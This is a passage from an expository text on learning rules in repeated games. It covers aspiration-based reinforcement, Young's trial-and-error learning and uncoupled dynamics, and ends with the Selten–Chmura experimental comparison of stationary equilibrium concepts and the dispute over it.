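An aspiration level can hinder learning, however, when a person faces chance rather than another player. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin studied moving aspirations in *Naive Reinforcement Learning With Endogenous Aspiration* (2000). A simple guessing task illustrates the difficulty. One option wins 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. Let p be the probability of choosing the better option under the Bush–Mosteller rule. With an aspiration level of 0, no payoff disappoints, and the average change in p is 0.4ℓp(1 − p), which always favours the better option. With an aspiration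 level of 0.5, an unlucky loss on the better option makes the person less likely to choose it again, and the average change becomes ℓ(0.7 − p). The person then tends to choose the better option only 70 per cent of the time, which is the probability matching that psychologists observed. If the aspiration level follows the person's average payoff, the figure is about 68 per cent.

### Firms that have to keep up with the average

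Other players' payoffs can also shape aspirations. *Keeping up with the Joneses* (Dixon, 2000) models an economy of many identical two-firm markets. A firm whose profits stay below the economy's average risks bankruptcy or takeover, so in the long run every firm aspires to at least the average. A firm keeps its strategy if its profits meet its aspiration. Otherwise it experiments, trying each possible strategy with at least some small probability.

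Dixon proved that if any markets collude at some point, the share of colluding markets approaches 100 per cent. Colluding firms always earn at least the average profit, so they never change strategy. In any non-colluding market with a dissatisfied firm, experimenting has some chance of leading to collusion, so the share of such markets shrinks to zero. Eventually nearly every market earns at least the average, which is possible only if nearly all earn about the same. Since some markets earn the collusive profit, nearly all must earn it.

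The firms never communicate or agree on anything. In a simulated Cournot market with 21 possible outputs, profits climbed to the collusive level, but with sudden drops. Whenever the average profit rose above the profit in a common type of market, all the firms in those markets started experimenting at the same time.

Dixon also showed how the result can fail. Suppose each firm earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone cooperator earns 0.

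- **Experiments without noise:** If dissatisfied firms always choose the best response to their rival, they always choose defection, and no new market ever becomes cooperative. Even a tiny chance of choosing cooperation instead restores the result.
- **Very profitable defection:** If a lone defector earns 6, a market with one defector averages 3 per firm, more than a cooperative one. With random experiments, only one market in eight is then cooperative at any time. Half have one defector and three-eighths have two. (Dixon gives the last two shares the other way round, but only this order produces his average profit of 2.125.)
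- **Unequal firms:** A firm with higher costs may earn less than the average even when everyone colludes, so it keeps experimenting. Collusion lasts only if such firms accept less.

He expected similar results for markets with more than two firms but did not prove them.

Facing the same rival repeatedly matters as much here as having high aspirations. Vega Redondo and Palomino (1996), in *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, also tied aspirations to the population's average payoff, but their players met new partners at random. If players responded strongly enough to dissatisfaction, some kept cooperating, but always fewer than half.

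### More than two players

Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma (2011), in *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games*, extended the model of Karandikar and colleagues to any finite number of players and actions. Each player has an aspiration level ρ. In every round, the player receives a payoff u and then does two things:

- **Adjusts the aspiration level** to ρ + ε(u − ρ) + r, within fixed limits. The tremble r is usually zero, but with a small probability λ it is a random number between −ζ and ζ.
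- **Chooses the next action.** If u was at least ρ, the player repeats the last action. If not, the player repeats it with probability 1 − c(ρ − u), or with a minimum probability h if that is higher, and otherwise picks another action at random.

With c = 0.2, for instance, a player who aspires to 3 and earns 1 repeats the action with probability 0.6.

Chasparis and colleagues' first theorem holds for every finite game. As trembles become rarer, players spend almost all their time in states where each player repeats one action and aspires to exactly the payoff it yields. Karandikar and colleagues had derived a similar result for two players, but their proof wrongly assumed that the process has the strong Feller property, meaning that a tiny change in the starting point causes only a tiny change in the probability of any later event. When one player trembles, the others' aspirations still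 follow an exact formula, so a tiny change in the starting point can move the probability of hitting a particular value from 0 to 1. Chasparis and colleagues proved their theorem without assuming the property.

The theorem does not determine which actions players will repeat. For that, Chasparis and colleagues turned to coordination games, which they define broadly. In the strict version, there is a set of desirable outcomes that everyone prefers to all the others. From any other outcome that isn't a Nash equilibrium, somebody can gain without hurting anyone. And from any undesirable equilibrium, one player's switch can start a chain of dissatisfaction that spreads to everybody. Their example is a stag hunt:

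| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **B** | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both players choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, but not a protected one. If one player tries A, that player gets 0 and the other gets 2. Both are now dissatisfied and may eventually reach the outcome where each gets 4.

Under some further conditions on payoffs and trembles, the share of time that players spend outside the desirable set approaches zero as aspirations adjust more slowly. In a simulation, six computers each decided which of their two neighbours to receive data from, and each link reduced the receiver's payoff by 1/8. They learned to form a ring, which connects all six with the fewest links, and their aspirations settled at the ring's payoff of 5 − 1/8 = 4.875.

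Some games have several desirable outcomes that favour different players. When devices share a radio channel, for example, only the device transmitting with the most power gets through. Chasparis and colleagues proved that in such games the share of the time that each of n players succeeds approaches 1/n as trembles become rarer and adjustment slower.

The efficiency theorem does not extend to the prisoner's dilemma or the linear public goods game. In both games, a lone defector earns more than under full cooperation, so no outcome is best for everyone. The theorem does not establish whether aspirations lead to cooperation when these games have three or more players.

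### Do the assumptions produce the cooperation?

One objection to these models is that they produce cooperation because their inventors chose assumptions that favour it. Recent work on large groups partly supports this objection. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) compares players who imitate successful others with players who respond only to their own payoffs. Both types play a public goods game in which the group's total contribution is multiplied by r and shared equally among N players.

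They proved that, under two standard forms of imitation, the average share of cooperators cannot exceed one half, because a free-rider always earns more than a contributor in the same group. This limit holds even when r is greater than N, where contributing is the dominant strategy and there is no longer a dilemma. Aspiration learners can exceed one half, but in the simulations of Foster and colleagues they did so only when r was greater than N. Even then, the cooperators' majority shrank as groups grew, and with 100 players it was very small.

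This looks hard to reconcile with the cooperation in the earlier models. Part of the explanation is timing, since only one player at a time reconsiders in Foster and colleagues' model. That player switches with probability

1 / (1 + e^(β(π − A))),

where β measures how strongly the player responds to the difference between the payoff and the aspiration level. Applying this rule to the two-player prisoner's dilemma, with A = 2 and β = 2, shows how much timing matters:

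| Who reconsiders each round | Average rate of cooperation | Share of rounds with mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **One player at random** | 35% | 5% |
| **Both players** | 73% | 64% |

If only one player can leave mutual defection at a time, that player earns 0 and soon returns, while the other earns 4 and sees no reason to switch. When both can move at once, they often switch to cooperation together. The objection is partly right, because this kind of cooperation depends on both players being able to switch in the same round. That assumption is reasonable for a laboratory game in which everyone chooses every round, but less so for firms that review their prices at different times.

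Inertia, a tendency to repeat the last action even after a disappointing payoff, matters less for cooperation than for games in which players need to choose different actions. Many of the theoretical results assume inertia, but Izquierdo and colleagues point out that Macy and Flache's model has none, and its players still learn to cooperate. Suppose instead that two players earn 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match, and both use win-stay, lose-shift with an aspiration level of 0.5. If both start with A, they keep switching together between A and B and never earn anything. A small chance that either player repeats an action instead of switching is enough to end this cycle.

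The models also assume that both players follow the same kind of rule. Against someone who always defects, a win-stay, lose-shift player with a fixed aspiration level of 2 is never satisfied and alternates between cooperating for 0 and defecting for 1. If the aspiration level can fall, it eventually drops below 1 and the player keeps defecting. A player guided by foregone payoffs would always defect in the prisoner's dilemma, so an aspiration learner who meets one should learn to defect too.

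Many people learn to cooperate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and aspirations are only one possible explanation. Izquierdo and colleagues note that most of the reinforcement models economists had fitted to experiments failed to predict this cooperation. In 2001 Ido Erev and Alvin Roth explained it with simulated players who learn which strategy to use over many rounds, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. In their account, people learn that reciprocating brings higher payoffs, whereas players with aspirations can learn to cooperate without being aware of another player.

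## Trial-and-error learning and convergence to Nash equilibrium

In the aspiration models, satisfied players don't look for anything better, but in H. Peyton Young's *Learning by Trial and Error* (2008; journal version 2009), they occasionally try another action and keep it if it gives a higher payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator who tries defecting against another cooperator earns 4 instead of 3 and goes on defecting.

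Young had in mind people such as commuters, whose travel times depend on the routes others take but who don't know those routes. His players see only their own payoffs, so the rule is completely uncoupled. They need not even know they are in a game. Yet Young proved that in almost any game with a pure Nash equilibrium, players who follow the rule will play such an equilibrium most of the time, however many players there are.

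Jason Marden, Young, Gürdal Arslan and Jeff Shamma had already proved that a simpler rule works in weakly acyclic games, in which players can get from any combination of actions to a pure equilibrium through a series of best replies, one player at a time. Under this rule, players experiment occasionally and adopt the new action only if it raises their payoff. In other games, the players' improvements may cycle. Young's rule gets them out of the cycle by also responding to a second kind of error. An active error is an experiment that doesn't raise the player's payoff, and a passive error is continuing with a choice that used to give a good payoff but has become worse because another player changed theirs.

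### The four moods

Each player remembers a benchmark action and a benchmark payoff, which works like an aspiration level. The player also has a mood, which determines the next action:

- **Content:** play the benchmark action, but with a small probability ε experiment with another one.
- **Hopeful or watchful:** play the benchmark action.
- **Discontent:** pick any action at random.

The player then compares the payoff with the benchmark payoff, and the table gives the next mood. The benchmarks stay the same unless the table lists a new one.

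| Current mood | Payoff lower | Payoff equal | Payoff higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Content, experimenting** | Content | Content | Content, with the new action and payoff as benchmarks |
| **Content, not experimenting** | Watchful | Content | Hopeful |
| **Watchful** | Discontent | Content | Hopeful |
| **Hopeful** | Watchful | Content | Content, with the new payoff as benchmark |

A discontent player who receives a payoff u becomes content with probability φ(u, b), where b is the old benchmark payoff. If so, the action just played and its payoff become the new benchmarks. Otherwise the player stays discontent and again picks an action at random. The proof requires only that φ is bounded away from 0 and 1, so a discontent player may settle for a poor payoff or reject a good one. It is natural, but not necessary, to assume that φ also rises with u and falls with b.

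The hopeful and watchful moods keep players from overreacting to other players' experiments, most of which last one round. Young thought the rule's elements were plausible, but he did not intend the rule to describe how people behave.

### Three commuters and two roads

Suppose three commuters each choose between road A and road B every morning.

| Users of road A | Payoff to each user of A | Payoff to each user of B |
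|---|---|---|
| **0** | – | 0 |
| **1** | 6 | 3 |
| **2** | 4 | 5 |
| **3** | 1 | – |

The players are in a Nash equilibrium when two are on A and one is on B. A player who left A would earn 3 instead of 4, and the player on B would earn 1 instead of 5 by leaving. No other split is an equilibrium. With one player on A, either player on B could move and earn 4 instead of 3. With all three on one road, any of them could gain by leaving. The game therefore has three pure equilibria, one for each player who might be alone on B.

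At the start, one player chooses A, two choose B, and all three are content with what they earn. In round 1, player 2 experiments with A.

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | A, earns 6, content | B, earns 3, content | B, earns 3, content |
| **1** | A, earns 4, watchful | A, earns 4, content | B, earns 5, hopeful |
| **2** | A, earns 4, discontent | A, earns 4, content | B, earns 5, content |

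By round 2 the players are at an equilibrium, but player 1 still has a benchmark of 6 and is discontent. In round 3, player 1 picks a road at random. If it is A, player 1 earns 4 and becomes content with probability φ(4, 6), in which case all three are content at the equilibrium. If φ(4, 6) = 0.6, for example, this happens in round 3 with probability 0.3.

If player 1 picks B instead, player 2 earns 6 and becomes hopeful, while player 3 earns 3 and becomes watchful. If player 1 returns to A in round 4, both become content again with their old benchmarks. But if player 1 chooses B again, player 2's payoff benchmark rises to 6 and player 3 becomes discontent. The players have then left the equilibrium and have to search for one again.

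Once everyone is content at an equilibrium, a single experiment has no lasting effect. If player 1 tries B, they get 3 instead of 4, so they return to A. The other players' payoffs change for one round and then return to normal, and so do their moods.

### What the theorem promises

Young's theorem has three conditions:

- The game has at least one pure Nash equilibrium.
- Experiments are rare enough.
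- The game is interdependent, which means that whatever everyone is currently doing, any group that leaves out at least one player can change the payoff of someone outside it by switching actions.

The road game is interdependent because anyone who changes roads changes everybody else's payoff. Every game without tied payoffs is also interdependent. With only two players, the theorem holds even if the game is not interdependent.

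With three players, the rule can fail if the game is not interdependent. Suppose player 3 always earns 2 and chooses which game the other two play. If player 3 chooses Up, they play matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. If player 3 chooses Down, their game has one. Once player 3 is content with Up, no other action gives player 3 a higher payoff and nothing the others do can lower it, so the others will keep playing matching pennies forever.

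The proof compares how many experiments it takes to leave different situations. If content players are not at an equilibrium, at least one of them can gain by switching, so one experiment is enough to change a player's benchmarks. At an equilibrium, changing benchmarks takes two experiments, together or in close succession. When ε is small, two such experiments are much rarer than one, so players stay at equilibria far longer than anywhere else.

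Young also had to show that players stuck in a cycle will find an equilibrium, and he used interdependence to do so. A discontent player acts at random and may happen to raise another player's payoff for two rounds, long enough for that player to expect the higher payoff, and then lower it for two rounds, which makes that player discontent too. Discontent can spread this way to every player, and they may then all choose an equilibrium by chance and become content in the same round.

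In the road game, the players leave the starting position when either player on B experiments, which takes about 1/(2ε) rounds on average. They leave an equilibrium if the same player experiments twice in a row or if one player from each road experiments in the same round. The first can happen in three ways and the second in two, so an equilibrium lasts about 1/(5ε²) rounds. With ε = 0.01, the players leave the starting position after about 50 rounds and stay at an equilibrium for about 2,000. With ε = 0.001, they leave after about 500 rounds and stay for about 200,000. When experiments are rarer, equilibria last longer but also take longer to find.

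The players never settle permanently. Young states that they will play an equilibrium at least 1 − ε of the time, where ε is the rate at which each content player experiments, but this is slightly too high. If three content players each experiment in 1 per cent of rounds, about 3 per cent of rounds contain an experiment, more than the 1 per cent this bound allows. His proof does support the similar claim that players can play an equilibrium for any share of the time below 100 per cent if they experiment rarely enough.

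### Equilibrium or the highest total payoff

The theorem does not determine which equilibrium players will reach if there are several. Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, simulated Young's rule with ε = 0.01 in a two-player game with two pure equilibria. Both players earn 2 at the first, and they earn 1 and 4 at the second. With three versions of φ, the players spent about 47, 71 and 12 per cent of the time at the first equilibrium, so the outcome depends heavily on how discontent players settle down. In the second simulation, they were usually at the equilibrium with the lower total payoff.

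Bary Pradelski and Young published a variant in 2012 that selects the pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In it, discontent players are much more likely to settle for high payoffs than for low ones. In 2014, Marden, Young and Lucy Pao published a rule that leads to the actions with the highest total payoff, whether or not those actions form an equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma, players using Pradelski and Young's rule defect almost all the time, while those using Marden, Young and Pao's rule almost always cooperate, because mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff (6, compared with 4 when only one player defects and 2 when both do).

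Marden, Young and Pao's rule differs from Pradelski and Young's mainly in leaving out the hopeful and watchful moods. The simplified versions of both rules in *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* (Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret, 2025) show why this matters. If both players are defecting and one tries cooperating for a round, the other's payoff rises from 1 to 4. A player with Pradelski and Young's four moods becomes hopeful, sees the payoff fall back to 1 and is content again. Without the hopeful mood, the player immediately adopts 4 as the new benchmark and becomes discontent as soon as the payoff returns to 1, so one experiment is enough to break up mutual defection.

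One experiment can also break up mutual cooperation, so what matters is where discontent players settle. Suppose each accepts a payoff u with probability ε^(0.1(4 − u)). The chance that both accept an outcome they have just reached is:

| Outcome | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 40% | 16% |
| **One defects** | 16% | 2.5% |
| **Both defect** | 6% | 0.4% |

As experiments become rarer, players become less likely to accept any outcome, but the relative advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection grows. Players are about six times as likely to accept mutual cooperation as mutual defection when ε = 0.01, and about forty times as likely when ε = 0.0001.

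Cooperation in the earlier aspiration models depended on the game's payoffs. Marden, Young and Pao designed their rule to maximise the total payoff in any interdependent game. This makes it useful for engineers who program every device in a network, but a person who cares only about their own payoff has no obvious reason to follow it.

### A proof that no rule always converges

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved a result that seems to contradict Young's. In their model, players adjust their mixed strategies continuously and without randomness. Each player sees everyone's current strategy but knows only his or her own payoffs. No such adjustment rule leads to equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games with a single equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell did not assume that players try to increase their payoffs, so the obstacle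 is that they don't know each other's payoffs.

One of their proofs uses a three-player version of matching pennies that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Each player chooses between two actions. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player earns 1 for succeeding and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses each action half the time.

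Suppose that only player 3's payoffs change, so that player 3 earns 1.5 instead of 1 for choosing the first action when player 1 chooses the second. Player 3 is then indifferent if player 1 chooses the first action 60 per cent of the time, and the new equilibrium probabilities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. A rule that always converges must let player 1 stop adjusting at these probabilities.

But player 1's payoffs are the same in both games. Because the rule is uncoupled, player 1 must also stay at 0.6 in the original game when the others play 0.5, even though this is not an equilibrium there. The same argument works for any other probability near one half. So if player 1 drifts away from one half while the others stay there, the rule does not move player 1's probability back, and the same is true of the other two players.

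Hart and Mas-Colell express this with the Jacobian matrix, which records how each player's rate of adjustment responds to a small change in each player's strategy. The diagonal entries, which describe players' responses to their own strategies, are all zero. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so here they add up to zero. For the kind of stability Hart and Mas-Colell require, every eigenvalue must have a negative real part, which is impossible if they add up to zero.

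The two theorems are consistent because they concern different games, learning rules and kinds of convergence. Jordan's game has no pure equilibrium, so Young's theorem does not apply to it. Young's players also choose at random and remember benchmarks and moods, whereas Hart and Mas-Colell's players respond only to the current strategies. Young requires players to be at an equilibrium most of the time, while Hart and Mas-Colell require them to approach it and stay. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules can keep players near equilibrium most of the time if players may leave it repeatedly.

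They also note that uncoupled rules can always reach a correlated equilibrium, a weaker kind of equilibrium in which players' choices may depend on a shared signal, as drivers' choices depend on a traffic light.

### Randomness and one more round of memory

In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) found that randomness alone isn't enough. Even if players can choose at random, no fixed uncoupled rule leads to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one when players can respond only to the last round.

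Suppose player 2's last action in the three-player example was a best response to the others' actions. We can again change only the other players' payoffs so that the current combination of actions becomes the only pure equilibrium. Player 2 would have to keep the same action in that game, and therefore also in the original one, because player 2's payoffs are the same in both. As a result, only one player at a time can change actions in the example, but reaching the equilibrium would require several to change together.

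Remembering two rounds solves the problem. Each player follows a simple rule:

- If everyone has just repeated their action from the round before, and the player's own action was a best response, play it again.
- Otherwise, pick any action at random.

Players search at random until they play the same equilibrium twice in a row, and then they stay there forever. This is a stronger guarantee than Young's, but players need more information. Unlike Young's players, they have to see what everyone did and know their own payoffs well enough to recognise a best response.

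The rule can also be very slow. Suppose ten players have two actions each and the game has one pure equilibrium. When everyone chooses at random, they play it with probability 1/1,024, and they have to do so twice in a row, which takes about a million rounds. In 2010 Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour proved that for any uncoupled procedure that finds pure equilibria, there are games in which the time required grows exponentially with the number of players.

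Games without a pure equilibrium need another method. Talebi describes Dean Foster and Young's regret testing, in which each player picks a mixed strategy at random and uses it for many rounds. If some action would have earned noticeably more on average, the player picks a new mixed strategy at random. Otherwise the player usually keeps the old one. Fabrizio Germano and Gábor Lugosi extended the method to more than two players and added a version in which players estimate forgone payoffs by occasionally trying each action. This version is completely uncoupled and can bring players close to a mixed equilibrium. But Talebi notes that the time the multi-player method requires grows exponentially with the numbers of players and actions.

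### Typical games and higher-order rules

An impossibility theorem can rest on a single game in which learning fails to reach equilibrium, and such games may be rare. In 2023, Tom Johnston, Michael Savery, Alex Scott and Bassel Tarbush studied how common they are by looking at which combinations of actions players can reach through best responses. They call a game connected if best responses by one player at a time can lead from every combination that is not a pure equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. They proved that almost every game with many players, no tied payoffs and at least one pure equilibrium is connected. Simple uncoupled rules therefore lead to a pure equilibrium in almost all such games, although no rule of this kind does so in all of them.

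Connected games with a pure equilibrium are also weakly acyclic, so the simpler experimentation rule of Marden and colleagues already works in almost all large games with a pure equilibrium. Young's moods are needed only for the exceptions. The exceptions can still matter, because the games people play are not a random sample of all possible games. Many games have no pure equilibrium. Melvin Dresher calculated in 1970 that a game with random payoffs has at least one with a probability of about 63 per cent when players have many actions.

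Memory can also help players reach mixed equilibria. A higher-order rule gives each player extra internal variables, which can track, for example, whether the payoff from an action has been rising or falling. The player can then respond to a trend before it ends. In 2005, Shamma and Arslan simulated players who responded to trends in this way, and the players converged to the equilibrium of Jordan's game.

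In 2023, Sarah Toonsi and Shamma examined the limits of this approach by studying higher-order versions of gradient play, in which players shift probability toward actions that currently pay more. They proved that for any game with an isolated equilibrium in which players use all their actions, some rule of this type converges to that equilibrium from nearby starting points, and still does so if the payoffs change slightly. But every such rule fails in some other game. A designer who knows the game can therefore choose a suitable rule, but players who know only their own payoffs cannot tell which one they need.

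### When payoffs are noisy

Young's players interpret any change in their payoff as a sign that somebody has changed their action. This works badly if payoffs also vary by chance. A commuter delayed by rain on two mornings in a row would become discontent and start choosing roads at random. Young suggested ignoring changes below some threshold, which helps if the noise is always small.

Taupin and colleagues developed a fuller solution for games whose payoffs vary at random, which they call random games. They first improved the version for games without noise. If players know that no payoff can exceed 1, anyone who earns 1 can stop experimenting. If some combination of actions gives everyone the maximum, players eventually reach one and stay there permanently. If none does, players spend almost all their time at the pure equilibria with the highest total payoff. If there are no pure equilibria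 either, they favour combinations with a high total payoff from which nobody can gain much by switching.

In the version for noisy payoffs, each player keeps the same action for τ rounds, averages the payoffs, and assigns the average to a bin of width δ. The player responds only if this bin is at least two away from the benchmark bin. With bins of width 0.1 and a benchmark between 0.4 and 0.5, for example, the player ignores any average from 0.3 up to 0.6.

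With suitable values of τ and δ, Taupin and colleagues obtain approximately the same guarantees as without noise. The guarantees are only approximate because the bins prevent players from distinguishing between combinations whose total payoffs are very close. Narrower bins reduce this problem but require longer periods. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives an idea of how long. About 500 rounds are enough to keep the chance that an average is off by 0.1 or more below 1 in 10,000, and about 2,000 are enough for an error of 0.05. If the three commuters used periods of 500 rounds and experimented in 1 per cent of periods, they would need about 25,000 rounds to leave their starting position.

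All the players also have to start and end their periods together. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, removed this requirement by combining aspirations with gradual reinforcement. Each player keeps a probability for every action. Suppose the player chose the last action with probability p, has an aspiration level of ρ and receives a payoff of u. The new probability of that action is

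p + ℓφ(1 − p),

where ℓ is a small learning rate. The factor φ, which is unrelated to Young's φ, is u if the payoff met the aspiration level. If not, it is u − ζ(ρ − u) or a small positive minimum h, whichever is higher. The probabilities of the other actions shrink in proportion. The aspiration level moves toward the latest payoff, but more slowly than the probabilities change. Finally, with a small probability λ, the player trembles and picks any action at random.

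With p = 0.5, ℓ = 0.1 and ζ = 2, a payoff of 3 raises the action's probability to 0.65 if the player aspired to 2, but only to 0.55 if they aspired to 4. A disappointing payoff still reinforces the action, whereas in the Bush–Mosteller rule it makes the action less likely. Because the learning rate is small, one unlucky payoff changes the probabilities only slightly.

To derive the guarantee, Chasparis first showed in a companion paper, *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (Chasparis, 2025), that players in any game with positive payoffs eventually spend almost all their time each repeating a single action, with an aspiration close to its payoff. He then showed that in weakly acyclic games these actions form a pure Nash equilibrium. The road game qualifies once we add 1 to every payoff so that none is zero.

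The guarantee requires small, bounded noise, rare trembles and a low learning rate. It also covers fewer games than Young's theorem, excluding those where players' improvements can only cycle. Like that theorem, it describes the long run and doesn't limit how many rounds players might need to reach equilibrium.

### Who would keep following the rule?

All these theorems assume that everyone follows the same kind of rule, but a player who notices that the others are learning might do better by abandoning the rule.

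At equilibrium in the road game, the player alone on B earns 5 and the two on A earn 4 each. If all three players follow Young's rule in the same way, each is alone on B about a third of the time and earns about 4.33 on average. If player 1 instead stops learning and always takes B, players 2 and 3 each earn more on A, getting 4 instead of 3 when the other takes A and 6 instead of 0 when the other takes B. They learn to take A, and player 1 earns 5 almost every round.

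Player 1 could discover this without knowing anyone else's payoffs, by staying on B for a few thousand rounds and comparing the average payoff with the earlier one. The outcome is still a Nash equilibrium of the road game, but following Young's rule is not a best response to two others who follow it.

If two players refuse to learn, they both stay on B and earn 3, less than the 4.33 they would average by learning, while the third earns 6 on A. Each player would therefore like to be the only one who refuses, and Young's theorem does not predict what they will do if several refuse.

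## Which comparison moves people's choices?

The learning rules use different comparisons, so they often predict different next moves. The table gives their predictions for a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each player 1. The player has an aspiration level of 2. For trial-and-error learning, this is the benchmark payoff of a content player who was not experimenting.

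| Rule | After mutual cooperation | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning direction theory** | Any change is toward defection | No reason to change |
| **Cumulative reinforcement** | Cooperation becomes more likely | Defection becomes more likely |
| **Best response** | Defect | Defect |
| **Aspiration-based reinforcement** | Cooperation becomes more likely | Defection becomes less likely |
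| **Trial-and-error learning** | Cooperate again | Defect again, then choose at random if the payoff is still 1 |

Repeated prisoner's dilemmas are a poor test of these predictions, because someone who keeps cooperating may be satisfied with a payoff of 3 or trying to keep the partner cooperating. Games like matching pennies, played against changing opponents, avoid this problem.

### Twelve games, five equilibria

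Selten and Chmura had 864 students each play one of twelve games for 200 periods. The students formed 108 independent groups of eight, with four people in each role. Six of the games were constant-sum, meaning that the two players' payoffs always added up to the same total. Participants in a pilot study had often reported trying to cooperate, which is pointless in a constant-sum game.

The first game was one of these:

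| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| **Down** | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

Selten and Chmura compared the observed frequencies in each game with Nash equilibrium, impulse balance equilibrium and three other concepts.

In quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, players tend to choose the better strategy but make mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If Up and Down have expected payoffs E(U) and E(D), player 1 chooses Up with probability

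e^(λE(U)) / (e^(λE(U)) + e^(λE(D))).

With λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the player comes closer to always choosing the better strategy. The expected payoffs account for the other player's mistakes.

In action-sampling equilibrium, which Selten devised, each player recalls a random sample of opponents' past actions and plays the best response to it. Selten and Chmura used samples of seven. In game 1, Up earns 1 more than Down against Left but 10 less against Right, so Up is the best response only if all seven sampled actions were Left. If opponents choose Left 66.4 per cent of the time, players choose Up with probability 0.664⁷, or 5.7 per cent. In equilibrium, each player's choice frequencies are those that this sampling produces, given the other player's frequencies.

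Payoff-sampling equilibrium comes from 1998 work by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein. The player recalls the same number of past payoffs from each strategy and picks the strategy with the higher total. With samples of six, player 1 picks Up in game 1 only if player 2 played Left in all six sampled plays of Up. A single Right would reduce the total for Up to 50, while six plays of Down always earn at least 54.

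These are the predictions for game 1 with the values of λ and the sample sizes that Selten and Chmura used. (They printed 0.088 for Up under impulse balance, but their formula gives 0.068.)

| | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| **Quantal response (λ = 8.84)** | 0.070 | 0.882 |
| **Action-sampling** | 0.057 | 0.664 |
| **Payoff-sampling** | 0.071 | 0.645 |
| **Impulse balance** | 0.068 | 0.580 |
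| **Observed** | 0.079 | 0.690 |

Selten and Chmura averaged the squared distance between predicted and observed frequencies over all twelve games. Impulse balance had the smallest average distance, followed by payoff-sampling, action-sampling, quantal response and Nash. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, but all three newer concepts did significantly better than quantal response and Nash.

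The games also allow a more specific test, because Selten and Chmura made each of the other six from a constant-sum game by adding a constant to player 1's payoffs against Right and to player 2's payoffs against Up. In game 7, for example, player 1 earns 4 instead of 0 from Up against Right, and 14 instead of 10 from Down. The difference between Up and Down is still 10, so the best responses are the same as in game 1, and Nash, quantal response and action-sampling equilibrium all predict the same behaviour in both games. Impulse balance predicts more Up in game 7, because 4 is closer than 0 to the security level of 9 and so counts as a smaller loss.

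Impulse balance predicts that Up will be more common in the second game of all six pairs, and in the published averages it was more common in five. The predictions for Left were less accurate. Impulse balance predicts that Left will be more common in the second game of five pairs and almost unchanged in the sixth, but it was more common in only three. Left was 13 percentage points less common in game 7 than in game 1, whereas the predicted change was a rise of 5 points.

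### A correction and a dispute about losses

In *A Correction and Re-Examination of 'Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games'* (2009), Brunner, Camerer and Goeree reanalysed the data and corrected errors in the calculations, which changed the ranking. Nash still fitted clearly worst, but the other four concepts did about equally well. The *American Economic Review* published their comment in 2011 under the title *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*.

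The correction improved the predictions of quantal response equilibrium most. With λ = 8.84, it is almost the same as Nash equilibrium, as the predictions for game 1 show. The comment's estimates of λ, for these games and others, were all between 0 and 3.62. With λ = 1, quantal response equilibrium predicts that players in game 1 choose Left 63 per cent of the time instead of 88, much closer to the observed 69 per cent.

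Brunner and colleagues also questioned why impulse balance, the only one of the five concepts that counts losses twice, had done well. They applied all five to a game from an earlier experiment by Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Palfrey, where impulse balance fitted much better than the others. Once they treated losses the same way in the other concepts, quantal response and the two sampling concepts fitted slightly better than impulse balance. This suggests that the advantage of impulse balance came from loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, rather than from balancing impulses.

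Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in their reply *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*, accepted the corrections but not this explanation. If loss aversion were the full explanation, adding it to the other concepts should improve their predictions in the twelve games too. Instead, it made the predictions of Nash equilibrium and both sampling concepts significantly worse. It made no significant difference to quantal response overall, improving its predictions in the non-constant-sum games but worsening them in the constant-sum games.

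They also objected that the earlier experiments were small. Another data set in the comment had eight independent groups, while theirs had 108. The best sample size for action-sampling ranged from 1 to 12 across the data sets, and one estimate of λ was 0, which means random choice. A concept that needs such different values for such similar games predicts little before the data are collected. Impulse balance has no parameter to adjust, because Selten and Chmura had fixed the double weight on losses in advance.

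The reply is convincing about the twelve games, but it does not restore the original ranking. In new tests, Selten and colleagues found no significant overall difference between impulse balance and the two sampling concepts. Impulse balance did better in non-constant-sum games, and the sampling concepts did better in constant-sum games. No comparison favoured quantal response. Payoff-sampling beat it overall, action-sampling did so only at the 10 per cent significance level, and impulse balance did so only in non-constant-sum games.

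Nash equilibrium therefore describes these groups poorly, and both sides accept this. But we can't tell from the contest which comparison people make, because the three models predict similar average frequencies. Impulse balance uses foregone payoffs, payoff-sampling uses the player's own past payoffs, and action-sampling uses opponents' past actions. To tell them apart, we have to look at what people do from one period to the next.

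### Simulating groups and predicting individuals

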